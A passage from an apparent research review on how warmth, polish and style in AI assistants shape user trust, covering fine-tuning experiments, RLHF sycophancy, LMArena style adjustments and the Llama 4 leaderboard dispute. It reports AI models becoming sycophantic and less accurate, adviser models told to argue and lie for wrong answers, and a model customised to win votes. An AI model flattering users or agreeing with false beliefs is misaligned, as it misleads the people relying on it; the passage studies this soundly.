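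Liao and Sundar explain the result by what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made people less inclined to think of the assistant this way, and they trusted it more. If they are right, people were treating apparent sensitivity to emotion as a sign of reliability, though a machine's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer. But the explanation is less certain than the effect, for the same reason as in Reani and colleagues' mediation model.

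The experiment also tested whether a chance to check the information would help. Participants saw one of four versions:

- no way to check
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button they could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to click before they could continue

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a news article from Penn State, where Sundar works, reports that nearly half of the participants given the choice to check did so. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button.

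People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, which was also a problem in Ding and colleagues' citation experiment. The compulsory button avoids this because even the most trusting participants had to click it. For the optional button, a fair test would compare everyone who had it, whether or not they clicked, with everyone who had no way to check. If clicking lowers trust and half of people click, offering the button lowers average trust by only half as much as clicking does.

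Every participant received false information, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether people who checked true answers would have kept trusting them, as they should if the check reveals the evidence. A button that only made people wary would have produced the same result, just as randomly placed hedges helped users of a search engine that was wrong half the time.

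### Praise, emojis and an extroverted adviser

*Personalized to Persuade* defined warmth more narrowly. In its experiment, 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, they decided again.

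The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. The warm version added a greeting, emojis and praise such as "Great question". Half of the participants also got analogies drawn from their own work, studies or hobbies.

People noticed the warmth, but they did not trust the warm assistant significantly more, either emotionally or as a competent adviser. Without the personal analogies, it was also less persuasive, shifting people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral version did. Adding the analogies removed this disadvantage, but the combination was no more persuasive than the neutral assistant without analogies. The evidence for these effects was only moderate (*p*-values between 0.017 and 0.033), and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant after adjustment for the length and readability of the answers.

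Warmth made no detectable difference to what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. A neutral assistant could therefore turn people against expert advice. Neither the experts nor the assistant was right or wrong, so these changes count as reliance but not as overreliance.

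Several things could explain why warmth didn't help. Participants already rated the neutral assistants at 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, so adding more may have made little difference. Praise may also have looked like an attempt to persuade, and earlier research found that emoticons make people seem less competent in formal settings. With only 100 to 103 people per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect on trust.

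This result is hard to reconcile completely with Liao and Sundar's. The two experiments differed in subject, since one assistant stated false medical facts and the other gave opinions about a budget. The assistants were also friendly in different ways. Sundar describes a conversational answer as one that seems tailored to the user's question, which could make it look better informed, whereas "Great question" and a smiling face can go in front of any answer. The user's uncertainty may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an earlier experiment in which warmth made people more willing to accept a chatbot's answers mainly when they were unsure, but nobody had anything at stake in Harborview.

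Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found that people trusted an AI adviser more when it had an extroverted persona, although it gave worse guidance. An extroverted persona isn't necessarily a well-meaning one, and because the persona and the quality of the guidance changed together, the study can't separate their effects. Still, it is a clear case of trust rising as accuracy fell. It also raises the possibility that changing an adviser's persona can change its advice.

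### How researchers made five models warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to use warm wording also makes it more accommodating. They noted that people often soften hard truths, tell white lies or avoid contradicting someone to stay on good terms. If warm wording and accommodating behaviour tend to occur together in human writing, a model that learns from this writing may associate them, and training it to use the wording could then bring out the behaviour.

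The researchers started with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing, advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 responses. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same.

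*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm responses. They tracked warmth by using an older language model to estimate how likely each response would be after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Responses that sounded more like a friend's scored higher. Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from that point. Human raters confirmed that these models' responses seemed warmer than the originals'.

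The original and warm models then answered the same questions from four tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that a user seemed to be asking about a relative. They took 500 questions from each of these, plus all 125 from Disinfo, a test on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared its marking with human judgments on a sample of 235.

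### How many more errors they made

The warm models made more errors on every test. The average increase was 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Across all models and tests, after statistical adjustment for the differences between them, the average increase was 7.43 points, or about one more wrong answer for every 13 questions. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

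The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the message contained | Additional errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Happiness, sadness or anger (average) | 8.9 |
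| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single context. The additional errors after expressions of anger, happiness or closeness to the model did not differ significantly from those on the question alone. A model that has learned to be comforting may be least likely to contradict someone who seems to need comfort, though the results can't confirm that this is why.

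The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on questions without beliefs or emotions was 6.8 points. So about 7 of the 11 additional points are present even when the user says nothing false. Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of agreeing with a stated belief, accounts for only about 4 of them. It can't explain the errors on the plain MedQA questions, which contain no opinion for the model to agree with.

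The warm models may also have been accommodating when users only asked a question. The Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the article gives an example. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax. A warmer one might call the idea interesting and add that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" This reply treats the myth as something the user would like to be true.

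The article's abstract says errors increased by 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.43. On plain questions, the average increase didn't reach 10 points on any test, and even a false belief combined with an emotion raised errors by an average of only 12.1 points. The range and the average can both be right if the range describes particular models under unfavourable conditions, but the article doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the range.

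The averages also don't show how much the models differed. In a chart of the changes by emotional and social context, the scale extends to about 25 points for Qwen-32b but only about 6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the most widely used of the models, apparently lost much less accuracy than the abstract suggests. For a typical question, 7 points is a better summary than 10 to 30.

### Alternative explanations

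Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers checked for this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a test of mathematical reasoning, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation, where there is more room to comfort the user than in a multiple-choice test. A company that ran only standard tests like these might not notice the problem.

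The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. The error rate was 0.32 percentage points higher for every 100 fewer characters, so the 143-character difference would account for less than half a point. After adjustment for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with "cold" responses that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If training on rewritten conversations were harmful in itself, these models should have become worse too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, with statistically significant differences in 79% of the conditions.

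Instead of training a model to be warm, a company can ask for warmth in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. When the researchers did this, accuracy often fell as well, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user had stated a false belief.

One weakness is that the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten training responses, about 1 in 70, with the originals. If GPT-4o occasionally softened a correction while making it friendlier, the models could have learned to soften corrections from those examples rather than from the tone. The cold models don't rule this out, since there is no reason to soften a correction when making it blunter. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of examples may have differed in more than warmth. A company that makes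 its assistant friendlier in the same way would get the same practical result either way.

### Newer models and the benefits of warmth

All five models date from 2024 and lack the separate reasoning stage that many current models use before answering, which might catch some of the errors. The fine-tuning was also simple, whereas large companies shape a persona with several kinds of training, often alongside training for accuracy. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a current commercial assistant.

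The researchers reply that they found the pattern in models of very different sizes from several developers, and with system prompts as well as fine-tuning. They also expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 over concerns about sycophancy as a sign that the problem exists in real products. The responses they trained on came from everyday requests, and more intimate conversations might have had a stronger effect. However, they note that real messages may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question, in which case their tests would overstate the risk.

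Given these replies, the effect is probably not limited to one model, but we can't tell from them how large it is now. GPT-4o's small loss may mean that more capable models are less vulnerable, or only that OpenAI's fine-tuning service works differently from the method used for the other four models, since the researchers could not use identical settings for both.

The four tests also don't measure the possible benefits of warmth. Someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis may value kindness for its own sake, and might be more willing to mention an embarrassing symptom or ask a second question if the assistant is warm. A colder assistant with accuracy 7 points higher would be of little use to a person who stopped talking to it. How much accuracy is worth giving up for warmth depends on the question. An error about a film's release date hardly matters, but one about a drug dose could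 be serious, and the increase in errors was largest on the medical questions.

### Warmth without agreement

Kindness does not require agreement. A good doctor can comfort a patient and still insist on a biopsy.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant's agreement with users affects their trust more than its friendliness does. The assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* praised people's questions but could not take their side because it did not know what they had decided, and its warmth did not detectably raise trust. *Personalized to Persuade* contrasts this result with a 2026 experiment by Eder and colleagues, in which people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. If agreement does matter more, a company could make its assistant less sycophantic without making it less friendly, but users might still trust it less. However, the two experiments used different tasks. A better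 test would vary friendliness and agreement independently in the same conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They tested neither approach and consider it an open question whether a model can stay both warm and accurate. The multiple-choice test results are mildly encouraging, because a model that can still produce the right answer should be easier to correct than one that has lost that ability.

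It is also unclear how often people would accept the additional errors. Liao and Sundar measured what people believed but supplied the false information themselves, while the Oxford researchers counted the models' errors but did not test whether users accepted them. Takayanagi and colleagues came closer in their study of financial advisers, where both trust and the quality of the guidance changed with the persona. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to give people the original and warm versions of the same model, have them ask both the same questions, and count how many wrong answers they accepted from each.

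## Whether AI companies compete on cues that raise trust

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, but companies still advertise warmth. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, quotes OpenAI's release note for GPT-5.1, which called the most used ChatGPT model "warmer by default and more conversational". It is tempting to conclude that companies compete to seem trustworthy instead of competing to be right. That accusation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

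- *Intent*: companies set out to make users trust assistants more than the assistants' accuracy justifies.
- *Selection*: companies train models on what people prefer, which spreads the cues people like whether or not anyone planned it.
- *Market reward*: a company gains more users by improving such cues than by improving accuracy.

Selection can happen at a company that sincerely wants accuracy, and a company could try to inflate trust without gaining any users.

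### How people's preferences shape a model

Companies collect *preference data*, which are records of which of two answers people liked better. They use these to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives an answer a higher score the more it resembles the answers people chose. They then adjust the assistant to write answers that score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer flattery or long answers, the reward model can learn to give those answers higher scores without anyone asking for them.

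Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight leaning can become a strong habit. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

In the idealised version of RLHF, training then changes how often the assistant gives each answer:

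new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

Here *k* is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 62% of the time people prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. That corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5. If the assistant agreed 30% of the time before training, it would agree 41% of the time after training with *k* = 1, and 76% of the time with *k* = 4. The numbers are invented, but they show that the assistant can end up favouring agreement more strongly than the people who trained it. The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed before training. With *k* = 4, an assistant that had agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7%.

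The effect depends on people favouring agreement. If they reliably preferred corrections, the same training would make the assistant more honest. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement with a false belief above a correction, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

According to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an answer's agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of whether people prefer it. People also choose longer answers slightly more often than shorter ones, and RLHF greatly amplifies this tendency.

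A cue can also spread even if users don't want it, because reward models acquire preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models' preferences for vague answers and for jargon differed most from the judges', while their preference for structured answers was much closer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models can favour the phrasing typical of particular model families, which could lead a company to train for that phrasing over quality.

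A company's written rule against sycophancy doesn't necessarily stop training from rewarding it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma model compared answers using a *constitution*, a document of principles, that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave answers higher scores for being sycophantic. This was a research exercise, not Anthropic's own training.

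The researchers' fix was to prevent the reward model from giving positive credit to behaviour known to be undesirable. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar fix, a penalty just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Length is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences, and its failure rate more than doubled on questions where people favoured the longer response.

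Companies rarely publish enough about their training to show how strong these effects are in their products. But their models' answers have changed in the direction we would expect from selection. Caoui measured responses from LMArena, a website where anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better response.

| Average response on LMArena | June to August 2024 | April to July 2025 |
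|---|---|---|
| Length in *tokens* (words or parts of words) | 563 | 995 |
| Passages in bold | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Responses with an emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Responses with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |
| Responses with an assertive tone | 42% | 48% |
| Responses with a tentative tone | 16% | 14% |

The questions also changed. Requests for practical guidance, for example, rose from 10% to 19% of the English conversations, and these may call for longer, more structured answers. The models also became more capable, so some of the extra length is probably useful. The table is consistent with selection for cues that raise trust, but it can't show how much of the change selection caused.

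### How LMArena adjusts for style

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched LMArena in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena, and it became a company in 2025. It had recorded more than 4.2 million votes by October of that year. AI companies cite its rankings when they announce models, which gives them a reason to care about what its voters like.

The site ranks models with the same formula that reward models use, except that each model gets a single strength, *s*, in place of a reward for each answer:

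probability that A beats B = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The trouble is that a model with long, handsome answers gets a high strength even if voters like nothing else about it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, introduced an adjustment that adds four terms to the formula:

probability that A beats B = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄)

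Each *z* measures how far the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headings, number of lists or number of bold passages. Each *g* measures how much that feature sways the vote. The computer estimates the *g* values and the strengths together, so that a model no longer gets credit for votes that its style can explain. For each feature,

*z* = normalised value of (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

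Dividing the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers makes it proportional. Before normalising, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one with an advantage of one unit in length (one standard deviation, if the researchers normalised in the usual way) would win 56% of the votes that weren't ties. With the same advantage in lists, it would win less than 51%. When the researchers left length out, the formatting coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

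Some models moved a long way in the rankings:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Two small, inexpensive models lost the most ground, while the first-place model stayed first. Style could therefore lift a model above stronger competitors, but it did not explain why the top model ranked first.

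LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right, so adjusting for length may remove some real quality. The adjusted ranking also doesn't measure accuracy. The formula corrects only for the features someone thought to include, so the ranking may still reflect votes for confident falsehoods.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the researchers accounted for length, formatting and model strength, the coefficient was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and close to zero for emojis, compared with 0.238 for length. A cheerful tone seems to have won few votes by itself, and much of its apparent advantage may have come from other qualities of the cheerful models.

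Responses in the site's "very negative" category beat neutral ones 54% of the time, although they usually lost to positive ones. One example bluntly and correctly told a user that Egypt had never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question was nonsense.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta's use of LMArena in 2025 is the clearest case of a company adjusting a model to win votes. On April 5, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. The announcement gave its LMArena score as 1417, but attributed that score to "an experimental chat version".

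The experimental version was not the one people could download. Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that it consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted responses in them, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version to the ranking. That version came 32nd, below several older models from competitors, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

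Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the benchmark site had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's report on the interview adds that the team used different models for different tests.

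The longer, more decorated responses probably contributed to the high score, since the experimental model fell in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, so style may not explain the whole gap between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private models that Meta tested on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. They found that the site let a few large companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. This would inflate a score even without customisation. If 27 equally good models were each scored with a random error of about 10 points, the highest scorer would look about 20 points better than it was. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

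The votes are also valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site and tested it on questions of the same kind. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mixture. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. A company that trains on the votes may improve its answers, learn the voters' taste in style, or both, and a higher win rate doesn't distinguish between these.

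The dispute is good evidence that Meta intended to please voters. It is weaker evidence that Meta intended to make people trust wrong answers, because votes don't measure trust and Meta did not release the experimental version for download.

### What companies decided about personality

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, and the sycophancy looks more like a result of selection than of intent. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people liked. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the problem as an accident, but its explanation matches the mechanism in the researchers' mathematics, and withdrawing the update would be odd if the company had wanted the flattery.

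Later that year, OpenAI faced pressure in the opposite direction when it released GPT-5 and users who preferred GPT-4o objected to losing it. OpenAI brought the older model back, which Caoui attributes to users' lasting preference for its style despite GPT-5's superior intelligence. Some users may have had other reasons, such as prompts and habits built around GPT-4o. But the episode shows that a more capable model doesn't automatically satisfy people who like the character of the old one. Anthropic has similarly observed that some users find particular Claude models more compelling "even when new models are more capable".

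OpenAI then released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is and how often it uses emojis. These settings could help people who find cheerfulness distracting or suspect that it sways them. They could also let people choose the manner they find most convincing without showing them whether the answers have become less accurate. Defaults still matter because many people never change a setting.

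OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. This may lead to better answers in unusual situations, but it gives outsiders fewer specific rules for checking an assistant's tone. As the experiment with Anthropic's constitution showed, stating a principle also doesn't guarantee that training will follow it.

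Employees might know more about a company's motives than its public documents show. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups in late 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. The workers described a wide range of risks from human-like AI, but they had competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant and lacked guidance and policies for managing the risks.

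This sounds more like neglect than a plan to exploit users. However, only four of the 30 participants worked on training models, and five others worked at organisations that sold their own generative AI products. The researchers, who worked at Google, asked about workers' perceptions of risk, not corporate strategy. The focus groups therefore can't rule out that executives at a particular company wanted to inflate trust.

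On the available evidence, companies deliberately make assistants pleasant and sometimes optimise them to win votes. These documents contain no evidence that a company decided to make users trust wrong answers. That is only weak evidence that none did, since a company would be unlikely to publish such a decision. Whether a company made that decision also matters less than it might seem, because selection can produce the same assistant without it.

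### When polish pays better than accuracy

A simple model shows when a company that cares only about attracting users would choose polish. Suppose users judge an assistant like this:

perceived quality = *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × polish

The weight *w* is the share of their judgment that depends on accuracy. It is low when users can't tell whether answers are right. Suppose also that one unit of effort buys either 2 points of accuracy or 5 points of polish. Effort spent on accuracy raises perceived quality by 2*w*, and effort spent on polish raises it by 5(1 − *w*). Polish pays better whenever

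5(1 − *w*) > 2*w*, which means *w* < 5/7, or about 0.71

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a company can gain more from improving polish than accuracy, even if accuracy counts for most of users' judgment. With *w* at 0.7, a unit of effort adds 1.5 points through polish and 1.4 through accuracy. The result also depends on polish being easy to improve. Once a company has made the obvious improvements and another unit of effort raises polish by only 1 point, working on accuracy adds more for any *w* above one-third.

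Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, provides the best evidence on what users reward. From the LMArena votes, he estimated how much people valued a model's intelligence, measured mainly by scores on standard tests, and how much they valued the length, formatting, readability and tone of its responses. He then estimated how much better off users were with the models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024, and repeated the calculation with style held at its 2024 average.

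The total benefit to users rose by 38% if they chose the best model for each question, and by 54% if they stayed with one company. Intelligence accounted for most of the increase, and style for the rest:

| Kind of question | Share of the gain from style, choosing a model for each question | Share of the gain from style, staying with one company |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29% | 32% |
| Maths | 32% | 35% |
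| Writing | 35% | 38% |
| Information seeking | 40% | 43% |
| Casual conversation | 43% | 46% |
| Practical guidance | 44% | 47% |
| All questions | 39% | 42% |

These results count against the strong claim that the market rewards cues instead of accuracy, but they leave a large role for style, especially in practical guidance. One possible explanation is that people rely on cues when they can't check the content, whereas a programmer can at least run the code. A more innocent one is that clear steps and a considerate tone are more useful in advice than in code.

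The percentages are not estimates of *w*, because they depend on how much companies improved each quality as well as on how much users valued it. The share for style may also be too high, because Caoui's main analysis counts length as style and, as he recognises, longer answers can be more complete. On the other hand, LMArena attracts engineers and researchers, who may notice quality more than most people do. Most importantly, the intelligence score measures the model and not the individual answer, so the study can't show whether voters preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain right one.

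Voters also preferred a neutral tone to a tentative one. A tentative response would win only about 45% of the votes against an otherwise identical neutral response. An assertive tone was slightly less popular than a neutral one as well. Users tend to take a plain statement as confident, so a company that trained on these votes could end up removing useful warnings without making its assistant boastful.

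### What pushes companies towards accuracy

People who can't judge a model's accuracy themselves can learn something about it from independent tests. Organisations such as Artificial Analysis run the same tests on every company's models, so companies can't gain an advantage by choosing favourable test conditions. People who read the results, or take advice from someone who does, are in effect using a higher *w*. Caoui found that voters favoured models with better test scores even though they didn't know which model they were judging, so the tests seem to measure something that users value. But users can't tell much from a good average score about whether a particular answer is right.

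Business customers can measure results on their own work. A firm that uses a model to process invoices can check a sample against the correct figures and find wrong totals, whether or not the model uses emoji. There is some doubt about how often businesses choose models this way. Caoui cites a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue, which examined OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. Customers there kept choosing closed models when open ones were cheaper and performed better. They may have had good reasons, such as reliability or the cost of switching, but they were not choosing on measured performance alone.

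In some respects companies' models have not become more alike, which suggests that the market did not strongly reward one set of cues. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models became more positive in tone between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's hardly changed and continued to give relatively short answers. OpenAI's models became easier to read, while Anthropic's became harder. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five companies' 2024 models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. In a separate test on four smaller models, accuracy was 91.4% even after the researchers had told the models to avoid formatting. So companies had room to keep a distinctive style, although a program can detect differences in wording that users would never notice.

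Polish is also easy to copy. A competitor can match an assistant's headings or friendly greeting with a few lines of instructions, whereas matching its accuracy may require a better model. A company that relies on style may therefore gain users only briefly. The competition could still leave every assistant more polished, because each company would lose users if it alone stopped adding polish.

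## How ordinary users check what assistants tell them

Polished presentation would do less harm if people learned from an assistant's mistakes. The employers on Freelancer.com did learn, but they saw how each job turned out. Someone who has only an assistant's answer must notice something odd in the conversation or look the matter up to catch a mistake.

### Learning from an assistant's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop following an adviser that keeps getting things wrong. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model that was told to argue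 for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

The adviser built a track record over four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer. As feedback, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participants' first answer to the fifth question | Feedback? | Switched if the adviser had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
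|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended on a question each student had felt unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The third, with 420 students, was a much harder test for the adviser because it ended on a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Everyone who switched therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

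Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference to how often students followed its advice. When the model had been wrong four times in a row, 48% of students still followed it in abandoning a right answer they had been sure of. When it had a perfect record, 38% did, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students followed the model with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record.

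However, feedback helped students judge the adviser but not the individual answer. Averaged over the two advisers in the third experiment, students accepted the final wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it. With feedback, they accepted fewer errors from the bad adviser and more from the good one. This is partly a result of ending the experiment on an error, since it makes sense to follow an assistant most of the time if it is nearly always right. Still, a user who has correctly learned that her assistant is reliable is less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

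Students could sometimes recognise a false argument without any feedback. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they did not become more sceptical of the model. They seem to have concluded only that it was wrong about a particular question. Similarly, people who found irrelevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment went on trusting the next few answers.

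Students' reliance on an adviser also didn't always match their trust in it. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed its advice on a question they felt unsure about. People mostly consult assistants on questions they are unsure about.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting persuasion. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly better, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation.

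### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. The American participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could well be due to chance.

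This comparison doesn't show that people trust a machine more than a knowledgeable person. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers assigned them a side to argue regardless of what they believed. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

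People with a human adviser also couldn't tell whether they were talking to a person or an AI. About half thought the adviser was an AI, and this belief made no detectable difference to whether they followed the advice. GPT-5's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote. The third experiment supports this, since simply stating the model's answer persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

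Flattery may have helped the advisers persuade people. The researchers had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, and advisers that flattered people succeeded more often. When a model's first message contained flattery, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, enough to turn a 60% chance into 79%. But the participant always wrote first, so the model may have flattered people who already sounded open to persuasion. Jones and colleagues adjusted for several features of the participant's opening message and still say that only an experiment could show whether flattery caused the difference. *Personalized to Persuade* varied praise at random, as part of a warm style, and the praise did not make its assistant more persuasive. GPT-5 was also very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the older GPT-4.5.

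These advisers were more dangerous than an ordinary assistant in one respect, because they defended false answers on purpose. A real assistant that gives a false answer by mistake may retract it when the user objects. Participants also had no money at stake and were not allowed to look anything up.

### Looking things up

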